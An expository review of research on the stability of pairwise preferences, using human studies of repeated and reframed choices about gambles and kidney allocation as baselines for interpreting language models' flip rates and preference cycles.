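# Human baselines for judging the stability of language models' pairwise preferences

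## What does it mean for a preference between two options to be stable?

A preference between two options is stable to the extent that the respondent would choose the same option if asked again, or asked a little differently. Psychologists and economists use forced choices between two options, called pairwise choices, to find out what people value, because picking one of two things is easier than ranking twenty. Researchers now put the same kind of question to language models and treat the answers as evidence of what the models prefer. Both uses assume that the preferences are stable.

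Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. In one pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life from the transplant, has one elderly dependent, has waited 5 years, could work 20 hours a week afterwards and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no elderly dependents, has waited 3 years, could work 40 hours and is obese. The answers split almost evenly, 53% for A and 47% for B.

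Suppose a respondent picks patient A, and then meets the same pair five more times.

- Unchanged, a few minutes later. If she now picks patient B, nothing in the question can explain it. Perhaps she finds the two patients nearly equal and something small tipped her, or perhaps her attention slipped.
- With the patients swapped, so that the one who stood on the left now stands on the right under the other letter. A change suggests that she leans towards a side of the screen or a letter, and not towards a patient.
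- Reworded, from "Which patient should receive the kidney?" to "Which patient should get priority for the kidney?" A change suggests that a word had a pull of its own ("priority" may call the waiting list to mind), or that she took the two questions to mean different things.
- Described as losses. The patients no longer gain 10 or 20 years with the transplant; they lose 10 or 20 years without it. The facts are the same, so a change suggests that the weight she gives a fact depends on how somebody presents it.
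- A week later. This is the hardest change to interpret. It may be noise again, or she may have thought the case over and changed her mind for a reason. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, argue that an AI system trained on people's moral choices should follow changes of mind and ignore the effects of tiredness, but that choices alone are a poor guide to which of the two has happened.

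Random variation also affects answers when the wording of a question changes. A respondent who changes her answer to an identical question one time in five will also sometimes change it by chance when the patients swap sides, and it is easy to mistake that change for an effect of the swap.

### Flips, reframings and framing gaps

A respondent flips when they choose different options in two presentations of the same pair. Someone who answers "A" both before and after the two patients swap positions has flipped, because "A" now refers to the other patient. The repeat flip rate is the share of answers that flip when exactly the same question is asked again.

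Reframing means changing the wording, order, labels or format of a question while the options stay the same in substance. The reframing flip rate is the share of flips between two framings of the same pair, given by the same person or model. Researchers have tried many kinds of reframing:

| What changes | Example with the kidney pair |
|---|---|
| Order | Patient B comes first |
| Labels | "A" and "B" become "1" and "2", or "Red" and "Blue" |
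| Wording | "Which patient should receive the kidney?" becomes "Who should get the kidney?" |
| Direction of the question | "Who should get the kidney?" becomes "Who should go without?" |
| Gains or losses | "Gains 10 years with the transplant" becomes "loses 10 years without it" |
| Format | Different capitals, punctuation or spacing, or a few typing errors |
| Language | The same question in Korean or Arabic |
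| Surroundings | The question follows several pages of unrelated text |

Most studies vary only a few of these. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, showed models every pair in four wordings and both orders, with random labels. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) varies the direction of the question, with prompts such as "Which city is larger?" and "Which city is smaller?" When the question is reversed, the scoring must be reversed too, because a respondent who names the same city both times has contradicted herself.

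It is sometimes debatable whether the substance of a question has stayed the same. Putting pages of unrelated computer code before a question doesn't change its substance, but a preamble that stresses long-term thinking hints at the answer when the choice is between a small reward now and a larger one later. If the respondent's preference changes after such a hint, that is weaker evidence of instability than a change after the option letters are swapped.

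The flip rates describe individuals, but many experiments show each framing to a different group of people. These experiments can measure only a framing gap, which is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares choosing an option under the two framings. The gap can be small even when many people flip. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose A under each framing, but 20 of them moved from A to B and another 20 moved from B to A. The framing gap is zero and the reframing flip rate is 40%. The gap can be smaller than the flip rate but not larger, because a gap of 20 points among the same people requires at least 20% of them to have flipped.

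### Three things called consistency

Writers on this subject use "consistent" for three separate properties. Repeatability means giving the same answer when the same question is asked again, invariance means giving the same answer to an equivalent question, and transitivity means making choices that fit a single ranking.

Invariance, the principle that a preference should not reverse when the frame changes, has long been a standard of rationality. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) counted it among the elementary requirements of rational choice and showed that people's preferences often reverse anyway. In a later paper, *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, they added that people obey the principle when they can easily see that it applies, and often violate it otherwise.

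Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If a respondent's preferences are transitive and she has an answer for every pair, even if that answer is "I am indifferent", then all her choices fit one ranking from best to worst.

A respondent can be repeatable, giving the same answer each time a question is asked, without being invariant to the order of the options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between receiving $3,000 and receiving a car. It answered "A" whichever option came first. A researcher who only repeated the question would have found no change in its preference, even though swapping the options reversed it every time.

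Researchers disagree about what such a flip means. According to *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), a model whose choice changes with the order or the labels is responding to surface form and expresses no preference. Mazeika and colleagues interpret answering "A" in both orders as a way of signalling indifference when the prompt doesn't allow "neither". They point out that GPT-4o chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. For the $3,000 question, the two interpretations are nearly the same, since neither the money nor the car determined the answer. But the results for the other two amounts show that a flip on one pair doesn't prove the model lacks preferences about money and cars in general.

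Preferences can also be transitive without being invariant. A doctor might rank patients by years of life gained when the form lists gains, and by time on the waiting list when it lists losses. Her choices on each form make a perfect ranking, and she always repeats them. But she gives the kidney in the opening example to patient B on the gains form and to patient A on the losses form.

Nor do repeatability and invariance together ensure transitivity. Take a respondent who always chooses the patient who is ahead on more of three features:

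| | Years of life gained | Dependents | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient P | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| Patient Q | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Patient R | 5 | 2 | 5 |

Suppose a respondent compares patients on years gained, dependents and waiting time, and chooses whichever patient is better on two of the three. P beats Q on years gained and dependents, Q beats R on years gained and waiting time, and R beats P on dependents and waiting time. She will give the same three answers every time, in any order and any wording, but no ranking of the three patients fits them.

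### One score per option, plus noise

A respondent may also have a fixed ranking of the options and still give different answers when asked to compare the same pair again. The random utility model describes this case by giving each option a fixed score. Each time the respondent compares a pair, independent noise raises or lowers each score, and she chooses the option with the higher result.

The commonest version is the Bradley–Terry model. If a is the score of option A and b the score of option B, then

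P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% when the difference is zero and rises towards 100% as the difference grows. The noise sets the unit, so a difference of 0.5 is small compared with the typical noise and a difference of 4 is large.

In a close pair, the respondent values the two options almost equally. If a − b = 0.5, the formula gives her a 62% chance of choosing A. Her answer flips between two askings if she picks A and then B, or B and then A, so the chance of a flip is 2 × 0.62 × 0.38, or about 47%. For a distant pair with a − b = 4, the chance of choosing A is 98.2%, and the chance of a flip is 2 × 0.982 × 0.018, or about 3.5%. Her answer flips about thirteen times as often on the close pair, although the noise is the same in both cases. Keswani and colleagues found this pattern in real choices. They estimated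 each participant's own scores for kidney patients, and answers were less stable where the scores were closer together.

The formula also implies that noise alone cannot raise a pair's repeat flip rate above 50%, the rate of a fair coin. A reframing flip rate, however, can reach 100%, as it does for a respondent who answers "A" whatever the order of the options.

Noise can produce cycles too. If a respondent values three options equally and picks at random from each of the three pairs, two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. So a quarter of the time she will seem to violate transitivity when she is only indifferent. To show that cycles come from something other than noise, a researcher has to repeat each comparison many times and look at the proportions. Under a random utility model, if she picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, she must pick A over C at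 least 80% of the time.

Chawla and colleagues ran this test on seven language models. In one set of questions, the models had to say which of two people a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose the male athlete over the male executive and the executive over the old woman, but strongly chose the old woman over the athlete. Even with the wording and order fixed, such cycles were too large and too frequent for any single set of scores with independent noise to explain. Chawla and colleagues propose that the models mix several transitive rankings, though they grant that noise correlated across comparisons could produce much the same pattern. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a single set of scores fits models' choices better as the models get larger.

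### Asking a language model

The usual prompt for a model looks like a survey item. It presents two options labeled A and B, asks the question, and ends by telling the model to answer with only one letter. The model then computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next, and the software turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to randomly select the next word or fragment.

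Temperature controls how much randomness enters the draw. If the letters "A" and "B" have scores s and t, and all other continuations are negligible, the chance of "A" at temperature T is 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − t)/T)). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap divided by the temperature. With a gap of 0.5, the model answers "A" 62% of the time at temperature 1, 73% at temperature 0.5, and always at temperature 0, where the software takes the most likely word. The scores are for the letters rather than the options, so they include any tendency to favour one letter. If the model writes reasoning before it answers, randomness also enters at every word of the reasoning.

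A model's repeat flip rate therefore depends partly on the temperature the researcher chooses. Suppose that one wording gives option A an advantage of 0.1 and another wording gives option B the same advantage. At temperature 0, the model never flips on a repeat and always flips on the reframing, so its preference looks firm but easily reversed by wording. At temperature 1, it flips about half the time in either case, so the reframing seems to have no effect, even though the underlying scores are the same at both temperatures. Mazeika and colleagues asked most prompts ten times at temperature 1 and found that changing the temperature barely moved the average score of each option, but the flip rate can change a lot, as in this example. People have no temperature setting, so researchers have to measure the noise in their choices as it is.

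A report that a model changed 15% of its choices is hard to interpret on its own, and the figure depends heavily on which pairs the researcher included. The respondent in the worked example would flip 3.5% of the time on distant pairs, 47% on close pairs, and about 25% on an even mixture. Spicer and Sanborn note that people, too, are often inconsistent when they repeat choices between risky options, and in two experiments they found that keeping the order of the trials fixed made no difference. In the kidney study, people departed from their own more frequent answer at most 1% of the time on pairs where nearly everybody agreed, and 12 to 14% of the time on contested pairs. A model that did so 13% of the time would be about as consistent as people on the contested pairs, but more than ten times as inconsistent as people on the agreed ones.

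## How often do people change their answer when the same question is asked again?

When people choose between the same two gambles a second time, they switch on roughly 10 to 30% of pairs. On moral questions, they rarely switch where almost everyone agrees, but where opinion is divided they switch at a rate closer to that for gambles. Economists and psychologists have repeated questions for more than 70 years because people kept changing their answers, while most theories of choice imply that they would give the same answer each time.

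### Gambles

Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, showed 155 people 47 pairs of gambles four times each within a single session. Each gamble had three possible outcomes, taken from −£1, £1, £3 and £5, with probabilities in multiples of 1/8. For example, one gamble might have chances of 2/8, 2/8 and 4/8 of winning £1, £3 and £5, and the other chances of 1/8, 5/8 and 2/8. The first is worth more on average (£3.50 against £3.25) but is twice as likely to pay the smallest prize. Participants saw no results during the session. At the end, the computer picked one of each participant's choices and played it for real money, so people had a reason to pick the gamble they wanted every time. The four answers to each pair give six comparisons between two answers, and the answers matched in 80.7% of these comparisons,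 so the repeat flip rate was 19.3%.

A longer experiment with fewer people gave a slightly higher rate. Twenty-eight participants made a choice in each of 72 pairs of gambles twelve times, in three sessions on different days of one week. These gambles had two outcomes each and a wider range of prizes. The answers matched in 76% of comparisons, so the repeat flip rate was 24%.

Both experiments mainly tested whether flips come from the person or from the other questions around the one being asked. A prize of £3 may look generous after a run of poor gambles and stingy after a run of good ones, so shuffling the pairs before each round, as most experimenters do, could itself cause flips. Spicer and colleagues repeated some rounds in exactly the same order and others in a different one. In the one-session experiment, rounds with matching orders were always two rounds apart, which could have hidden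 a benefit of matching, so they varied the sequence of rounds in the three-day experiment. Matching made no difference in either experiment. Their Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, favour "no effect" by about 100 to 1 and 200 to 1. Earlier researchers who shuffled their pairs therefore probably did not mistake an effect of order for noise in the chooser.

Those earlier rates vary a good deal. In *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?*, Hey (2001) asked people about the same set of gambles five times. Glöckner and Pachur (2012) asked people twice about some of the pairs later used in the three-day experiment. In *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory*, Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues (2023) analysed choices that people in Berlin had made twice, about two weeks apart.

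| Study | Design | Agreement rate | Repeat flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hey | Five rounds; only neighbouring rounds compared | 89.8% | 10.2% |
| Spicer and colleagues, one session | 155 people, 47 pairs, four rounds | 80.7% | 19.3% |
| Glöckner and Pachur, as cited by Spicer and colleagues | Two rounds | 79% | 21% |
| Spicer and colleagues, three days | 28 people, 72 pairs, twelve rounds | 76.0% | 24.0% |
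| Kovalenko and colleagues | 142 people, 91 pairs, two rounds two weeks apart, display order reversed | About 71% | Slightly over 29% |

Some of the spread comes from how far apart the two askings were. In both experiments by Spicer and colleagues, agreement fell as more rounds separated two showings of a pair, though it did not seem to matter whether the showings were on the same day. Hey's figure counts only neighbouring rounds, where agreement is highest. Judging by the size of the effect in Spicer and colleagues' one-session experiment, counting only neighbouring rounds there would have raised agreement by about two percentage points, but the gap to Hey's figure is nine. The rest of the gap may come from Hey's larger set of gambles, from showing the chances as slices of a circle rather than printed fractions, or from differences between the two groups of people.

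People also change their answers less often as the questions are repeated. In the one-session experiment, most of the improvement came after the first round, while in the three-day experiment agreement kept rising. Hey found that the noise faded with repetition for some participants but stayed high for others.

Choices did not improve as flips became rarer, at least by the usual measure of average payout. In the one-session experiment, 88% of participants became less likely to choose the gamble with the higher average payout over the rounds. They increasingly chose whichever gamble was less likely to pay the lowest prize. In the three-day experiment, participants increasingly chose the gamble whose worst outcome was less bad. They also decided faster. Spicer and colleagues suspect that people were settling on simple rules, and cannot rule out tiredness as a cause. A low repeat flip rate is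 therefore poor evidence that somebody has thought a choice through.

On 48 of the 91 pairs in the Berlin data, more than 30% of participants switched their answer. But the more popular lottery changed in only four pairs, all with options of similar average value.

Kovalenko and colleagues work on quantum decision theory, which borrows its mathematics from quantum physics and treats every choice as a draw from a set of probabilities. They used these data for a simple test. Suppose that everybody has the same probability p of choosing the more popular lottery in a pair, and draws afresh each time. The share of people who switch should then be

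2p(1 − p)

The formula predicts a switch rate of 48% for a pair that splits 60 to 40, and 18% for a pair that splits 90 to 10. It has no free parameters and follows the general shape of the data well, but it predicts too many switches, especially on evenly split pairs. Any theory in which people choose at random with fixed probabilities gives the same formula, so the fit doesn't favor the quantum theory over the others.

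The likely reason is that people differ. If half the group choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 30% of the time, A still gets 60% of the choices overall, but only 30% of people switch. Kovalenko and colleagues got a close fit once they divided the participants, about three to one, into people who lean towards the popular option and people who lean against it. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) makes the general point with the same 60% share, which could mean that every person picks A with a probability of 60%, or that 60% of people always pick A and the rest never do. A researcher who asks each person only once cannot tell which is true.

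Kovalenko and colleagues put the switching rates in earlier work at 20 to 30%, with some tasks close to 50%.

### Moral choices

The kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues repeated its questions more often than any of the gambling experiments. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared in every session. In the larger of the study's two parts, with 52 people in the analysis, those six appeared twice per session, so one person could see the same pair twenty times. Between showings, the patients switched sides and their features changed order, to keep people from recognising a pair. These layout changes may therefore explain some of the flipped answers, both here and in the Berlin data, where the display was reversed the second time.

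The study measured the majority share, which is the fraction of a person's answers to a pair that match their more frequent answer. It averaged at least 99% on the three pairs where nearly everybody agreed, and 86 to 88% on the three contested pairs. These numbers are higher than the agreement rates for gambles partly because the majority share is a more lenient measure. Someone who picks one patient eight times in ten has a majority share of 80%, but if their answers are compared two at a time, 16 of the 45 comparisons disagree.

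People varied widely around these averages. Only 5 of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. On each contested pair, between 15 and 23 people always gave the same answer, while three or four split their answers almost evenly. (The published counts add up to 55 people instead of 52, so they are approximate.) In the smaller part of the study, with 19 people and simpler descriptions, two of the three pairs meant to divide opinion did not, and majority shares on them averaged 94% and 95%. The third pair did divide people, and majority shares on it averaged 90%.

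A group can be divided even when each member has a fairly settled answer. This accounts for most of the 53 to 47 split on the pair with the underweight patient and the obese one. Participants gave their own more common answer 86% of the time on average, whereas the average would have been around 60% if they had all chosen at random.

Another analysis in the same study seems to suggest the opposite. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and used the models to predict a choice for every possible pair of patients. The predictions matched 79.6% of the time for two sessions of the same person, and 73.4% of the time for two different people. The researchers were surprised that the difference was so small, but the true difference is probably larger than six points. The models for comparing people were fitted to all of a person's sessions, whereas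 each session's model was fitted to at most 60 answers. With so few answers, the predictions vary between sessions even when the respondent is consistent. For artificial respondents who followed a fixed rule, the predictions from two sessions matched only 88.6% of the time.

People change their answers at similar rates in moral dilemmas like the trolley problem. According to Boerstler and colleagues, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found in 2023 that 8 to 20% of participants changed their verdict on whether somebody should sacrifice a few people to save more. These dilemmas ask people to choose between acting and doing nothing, while a kidney question asks which of two people to help. Brain studies suggest that people make the two kinds of judgment differently.

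In the much larger follow-up by Keswani and colleagues, 404 of 1,410 participants gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions, held up to three days apart. Each patient had eight features. In the easiest repeated pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest, four favoured each. On average, people departed from their own more frequent answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and least often on the easy pairs. The rates for the contested pairs in the earlier study, 12 to 14%, fall in the middle of that range.

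### Why people flip

Carelessness seems to explain only a little of why people change their answers. Spicer and colleagues included a few pairs in which one gamble was plainly better, and excluded anyone who often got these wrong. That removed 11 of 166 people in one experiment and 1 of 29 in the other. The flip rates of 19% and 24% come from the people who remained.

Accidental choices don't explain the changes well either. In the larger part of the kidney study, people had to confirm every choice in a window, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Careless answers should also be quick, but people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. On the pair that split 53 to 47, they averaged 13.7 seconds for unusual answers and 9.1 seconds for usual ones. The gap was 1.4 and 3.3 seconds on the other two contested pairs. Haste may still matter for some people. Among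 participants with unstable answers in Keswani and colleagues' study, those who also kept changing how much weight they gave each feature answered faster than those whose weights stayed steady.

Slow answers suggest that people flip when they find the choice hard, and the best-supported explanation is that the two options are close in value. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature, then added up the weights to score every patient. On contested pairs, people with a larger gap between the two patients' scores gave more stable answers (a correlation of 0.43). The number of features that differed mattered much less. One of the agreed pairs differed on all five features, like the contested pairs, yet its average majority share was 99%.

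Part of that correlation could come from how Boerstler and colleagues fitted the scores. They used all of a person's answers, including those on the repeated pairs, so wavering on a pair would pull its two scores together. Keswani and colleagues found the same link after fitting the scores only to pairs that were not repeated, which makes their evidence safer. The link is less clear for gambles, perhaps because average payout is only a rough guide to what a gamble is worth to a particular person. A larger gap in average payout went with fewer flips in the one-session experiment, but the evidence was mixed in the three-day experiment.

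Keswani and colleagues argue that instability is more than random noise because it correlates with how difficult people find a pair, how many features they use and how long they take. The correlation with difficulty doesn't establish their claim, since a random utility model also predicts that correlation.

Two options can be hard to compare even when one is clearly better, as with two health insurance plans that differ in price, doctors and coverage. Economists have tried to detect this difficulty in data pooled across people. In one snack experiment that Si discusses, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time. If only the gap in value mattered, they should have chosen KitKat over fruit snacks at least 84% of the time, but they did so only 61% of the time. This could be because chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, or because the group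 included chocolate lovers and fruit lovers who were each perfectly consistent. Si tested two such datasets, and in both, differences between people explained the pattern well without any difficulty of comparison. Closeness in value therefore remains the simpler explanation, though confirming it would require many repeated choices from the same individuals.

People may value some pairs of options equally. A forced choice makes them name one anyway, and their answer may change the next time without any change in what they want. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) offered 138 participants menus of gift-card bundles and let them choose as many as they liked from each. At the end he drew one menu at random, and anyone who had chosen everything on it received a random item from it, so people with a favourite had a reason to choose only that. Even so, people chose both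 options on 16% of the two-item menus, and 71% of participants chose everything on at least one menu.

If people are indifferent on 16% of pairs and pick at random when forced to choose, they will change their answer on half of those pairs, or 8% of all pairs. Repeat flip rates for gambles are mostly between 19% and 29%, so on these numbers indifference would account for well under half of the flips. This estimate is rough, because the 16% figure is for gift cards and people may be indifferent between gambles more often.

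Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, looked for indifference in repeated choices. They showed 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 menus of two to four lotteries, five times each, and let them put off a decision at a small expected cost. They then found the ranking that best matched each person's choices, allowing ties. About a quarter of the participants were consistent with a single ranking across all 75 decisions, and about half of those had at least one tie. So some people who look unstable under a test that doesn't allow ties are only indifferent. The other three quarters contradicted themselves at least once even with ties allowed. Counting ties needs limits, though, and Davidson and Marschak warned in 1959 that a researcher who reads every inconsistency as indifference will find indifference everywhere.

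Forcing people to choose may make them change their answers more often. Participants in Dohmen and Gerasimou's study could put off a decision, but they seldom did, and mostly on the harder menus. The study had no forced-choice group for comparison, but Dohmen and Gerasimou cite three earlier studies in which people chose more consistently when they were free not to choose. The flip rates above for gambles and kidney patients all come from forced choices, so they may overstate how unsettled people's preferences are.

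A person might also vary her answers on purpose. Someone who thinks two patients have an equal claim could spread her choices between them out of fairness, and a gambler might spread hers to limit the risk. None of these studies directly tests deliberate randomising. Gerasimou's participants who took both options were accepting a random draw, but they could equally have been indifferent or have liked leaving the choice to chance. Spicer and colleagues paid out on only one choice, which removed the motive to spread risk across many, and people still flipped on about one comparison in five. Their participants also flipped less as the rounds went on, although someone who wanted to mix her answers would have had no reason to stop.

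That decline suggests learning, and the experiment by Dohmen and Gerasimou supports it. In the last round of 15 menus, 57.5% of participants made choices that fitted a single strict ranking, nearly twice as many as in the first round, even though they received no feedback on results between rounds. Those who learned to be consistent scored higher on tests of cognitive ability than those who did not. The rise in consistency is compatible with the finding that people did not get better at picking the higher average payout, because a person who settles on avoiding the worst prize becomes easier to describe with one ranking whether or not the rule earns her more. Learning also leaves many flips unexplained, since the choices of more than two fifths of participants still did not fit a single strict ranking in the last round.

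People may also change their minds. Keswani and colleagues tried to separate this from noise by measuring how steady each participant's answers to the repeated pairs were, and how steady the weights behind all her answers were from session to session. They split the participants at the median on each measure.

| | Steady weights | Shifting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Steady answers | 147 people | 49 people |
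| Unsteady answers | 55 people | 153 people |

The 55 people with unsteady answers but steady weights seem to have followed a fixed rule noisily. The 153 whose answers and weights both moved are harder to classify, because a model fitted to very noisy answers will produce unstable weights even if the person's rule is fixed. One result suggests that many of them did change their rule. In three of four tests on this group, a model trained on one session made more errors the further ahead it had to predict. If the answers were only noise around a fixed rule, the model would be equally inaccurate at every distance.

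Evidence of change still doesn't show whether people thought the change through. The people with steady answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired and looked only at the features they cared about most. Keswani and colleagues argue that to tell which it was, researchers will have to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices.

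## How much do people's choices change when the question is reframed?

Rewording a question can move the share of people who choose an option by 50 percentage points, though a typical effect is closer to 20. Most researchers show each wording to different people, so these figures don't measure how many individuals change their answer. The clearest evidence of individual changes comes from experiments in which the same people choose between two gambles and also put a price on each. In those experiments, 33 to 46% of preferences reverse.

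### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States is preparing for an unusual disease, which experts expect to kill 600 people. The students had to pick one of two programmes to fight it. One group of 152 people read these descriptions:

- Programme A will save 200 people.
- Programme B has a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody.

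Another group, of 155 people, read the same story with different descriptions:

- Under programme C, 400 people will die.
- Programme D has a 1/3 chance that nobody will die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 will.

Programmes A and C are identical, as are B and D. Yet 72% of the first group chose the sure programme and only 22% of the second group did, a framing gap of 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in several other groups, including university faculty and physicians.

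They explain it with prospect theory, their account of how people value risky options. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life or dollar counts for less than the one before. Saving 200 lives therefore feels worth more than a third of saving 600, so the sure programme looks better than the gamble. For the same reason, 400 deaths feel more than two thirds as bad as 600, so the gamble looks better. The wording sets the reference point, because people tend to start from 600 deaths when they read "saved" and from none when they read "die".

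Readers may not see the two versions as equivalent, however. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader could suppose that a few of them might survive too. When Druckman described the sure programme in full, as saving 200 people and letting 400 die, the framing effect disappeared. The full description both adds the missing outcome and mixes positive and negative wording, so his result doesn't show which change removed the effect.

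Framing gaps also appear when money is at stake. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, one participant in ten played for real money. Some participants considered a game with a 75% chance of ending with nothing. If it continued, they would receive either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, and they had to choose between these in advance. Of these participants, 74% chose the $30. Others saw the same odds combined into one step, as a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, and only 42% chose the $30. People seem to have treated the $30 in the two-stage game as certain, although they had only a 25% chance of receiving it.

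### How large is a typical framing effect?

The disease problem is an unusually strong case, and it represents only one kind of framing. Levin and colleagues proposed a division into three kinds in 1998, which many researchers still use:

- Risky-choice framing describes the outcomes of a sure option and a gamble as gains or as losses, as in the disease problem.
- Attribute framing describes one feature of one thing positively or negatively. Ground beef is 80% lean or 20% fat, and people say how good they think it is.
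- Goal framing stresses either the benefit of doing something or the cost of not doing it. A leaflet might tell patients what they gain by going to a check-up or what they lose by missing it.

Only risky-choice framing normally involves a pairwise choice. In attribute framing, people usually rate a single item, and goal framing tests how persuasive a message is, so a large effect of either kind is weak evidence of how often people would switch between two options.

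Piñon and Gambara, in *A meta-analytic review of framming effect*, pooled 51 studies published between 1997 and 2003, with nearly 13,500 participants. They measured effects with d, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The effect was 0.44 for both risky-choice and goal framing, and 0.26 for attribute framing. But later meta-analyses, including Gallagher and Updegraff (2012) and Nabi and colleagues (2020), found very small effects of goal framing, most of them not statistically significant.

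For a choice between two options, a d of 0.44 means that roughly 60% of one group and 40% of the other choose the sure option, a gap of about 20 points. The disease problem's 50-point gap converts to a d of about 1.2, so treating it as the normal human response to reframing overstates that response by a factor of two or more.

Averages of published studies can be too high because journals prefer significant results. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis, which covered 136 studies and 230 effect sizes, found a reliable effect of moderate size. Steiger and Kühberger (2018) reanalyzed its data with p-curve, a method that estimates the true effect size from the distribution of significant p-values alone. They still found an effect after this correction, and its size varied with the design of the task, though not dramatically.

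Some of this variation comes from what is at stake. *The effects of framing, reflection, probability, and payoff on risk preference*, another meta-analysis, confirms that people tend to avoid risks when the outcomes look like gains and seek them when the outcomes look like losses. It also links willingness to take risks to payoff size, the probabilities, and whether the options involve money or human lives. A rate measured on gambles for a few euros may therefore be a poor guide to choices about patients.

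Framing affects moral judgments at least as much as it affects choices between gambles. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* pools 146 experiments with 49,564 participants, in which researchers described an action's outcomes either positively (such as lives saved) or negatively (such as lives lost). The average effect size was d = 0.50 in the experiments that showed the two descriptions to different people.

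### From a framing gap to a flip rate

Framing gaps between separate groups don't give a flip rate, but they do set limits on it. Suppose that the two groups in the disease experiment were alike, that each person had one fixed answer to each version, and that seeing one version would not have affected the answer to the other. If everybody had answered both, 72% would have chosen the sure programme when the question was about lives saved, and 22% when it was about deaths. Very different populations fit those two numbers:

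| Choice when the wording is "saved", then "die" | Fewest possible flips | Most possible flips |
|---|---|---|
| Sure programme, sure programme | 22% | 0% |
| Sure programme, gamble | 50% | 72% |
| Gamble, sure programme | 0% | 22% |
| Gamble, gamble | 28% | 6% |
| Flip rate | 50% | 94% |

The flip rate is lowest if everyone who changes their choice switches from the sure programme to the gamble, and it rises as more people switch the other way.

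The general formula is short. If p and q are the shares choosing an option in the two framings, and x is the share who would choose it in both, then

flip rate = p + q − 2x

The experiment measures p and q but not x, which must lie between p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of p and q. In the disease problem, x can be anything from 0 to 22%. If people's answers to the two versions were statistically independent, x would be 0.72 × 0.22, or about 16%, and 62% of people would flip.

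The limits are even wider for an ordinary framing effect. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other choose the sure option, the flip rate could be anywhere from 20% to 100%. In the two-stage game, it could be from 32% to 84%. The same limits apply if people's answers also vary by chance and each person answers once under each framing.

The limits come together when everybody agrees in one of the framings, as happened with another pair of questions from Tversky and Kahneman. They asked 150 people to make two decisions at the same time:

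- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance to gain $1,000;
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000.

The most popular combination, chosen by 73%, was the sure gain with the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite combination, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman offered 86 people the two combinations with the amounts already added up, all of them chose the better one. If the original 150 people would have done the same, the 73% would all have reversed their preference, so the flip rate between the two combinations can be worked out without asking anyone twice.

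That reversal would also be hard to justify as a matter of taste, because the popular combination is worse in every case. People did not notice this until someone did the addition for them, which supports Tversky and Kahneman's view that people follow the rules of consistent choice when they can see that those rules apply.

### When the same people see both wordings

Hollard, Maafi and Vergnaud (2015), in *Consistent inconsistencies?*, showed both framings to the same 41 people in Paris, using a design by De Martino and colleagues. A participant reads that she has received, for example, €10, and then chooses between a sure amount and a gamble with a 40% chance of keeping the whole €10. The sure option is described as "keep €4" in one framing and "lose €6" in the other. Both descriptions leave her with €4, which is also the gamble's average payoff.

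Each person answered 16 such questions in both framings, 32 in all, in random order. They answered the same 32 again after a round of different questions. Participants had five seconds for each answer, and the computer paid out on one of their choices.

Over the two rounds, people gambled 42.6% of the time when the sure option was an amount to keep and 49.5% when it was an amount to lose. This 7-point framing gap is much smaller than the 19 points De Martino and colleagues found with the same kind of question. It also averages over people who moved in opposite directions, since 14 of the 41 gambled more in the "keep" framing, contrary to the prediction of prospect theory.

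The question-by-question results vary even more. In the opening round, people took the sure amount under "keep" and the gamble under "lose" on zero to 50% of questions, depending on the person. They did the opposite on zero to 31%. Hollard and colleagues give these ranges but no average, so the group's overall reframing flip rate is unknown. It is almost certainly far above 7%, since the same people changed about 29% of their answers when they saw exactly the same question again.

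That repeat flip rate is at the high end of what other researchers have found for gambles. The time limit may have contributed, and so may the choice of questions. The sure amount always equalled the gamble's average value, so anyone who neither seeks nor avoids risk would have had no preference between them.

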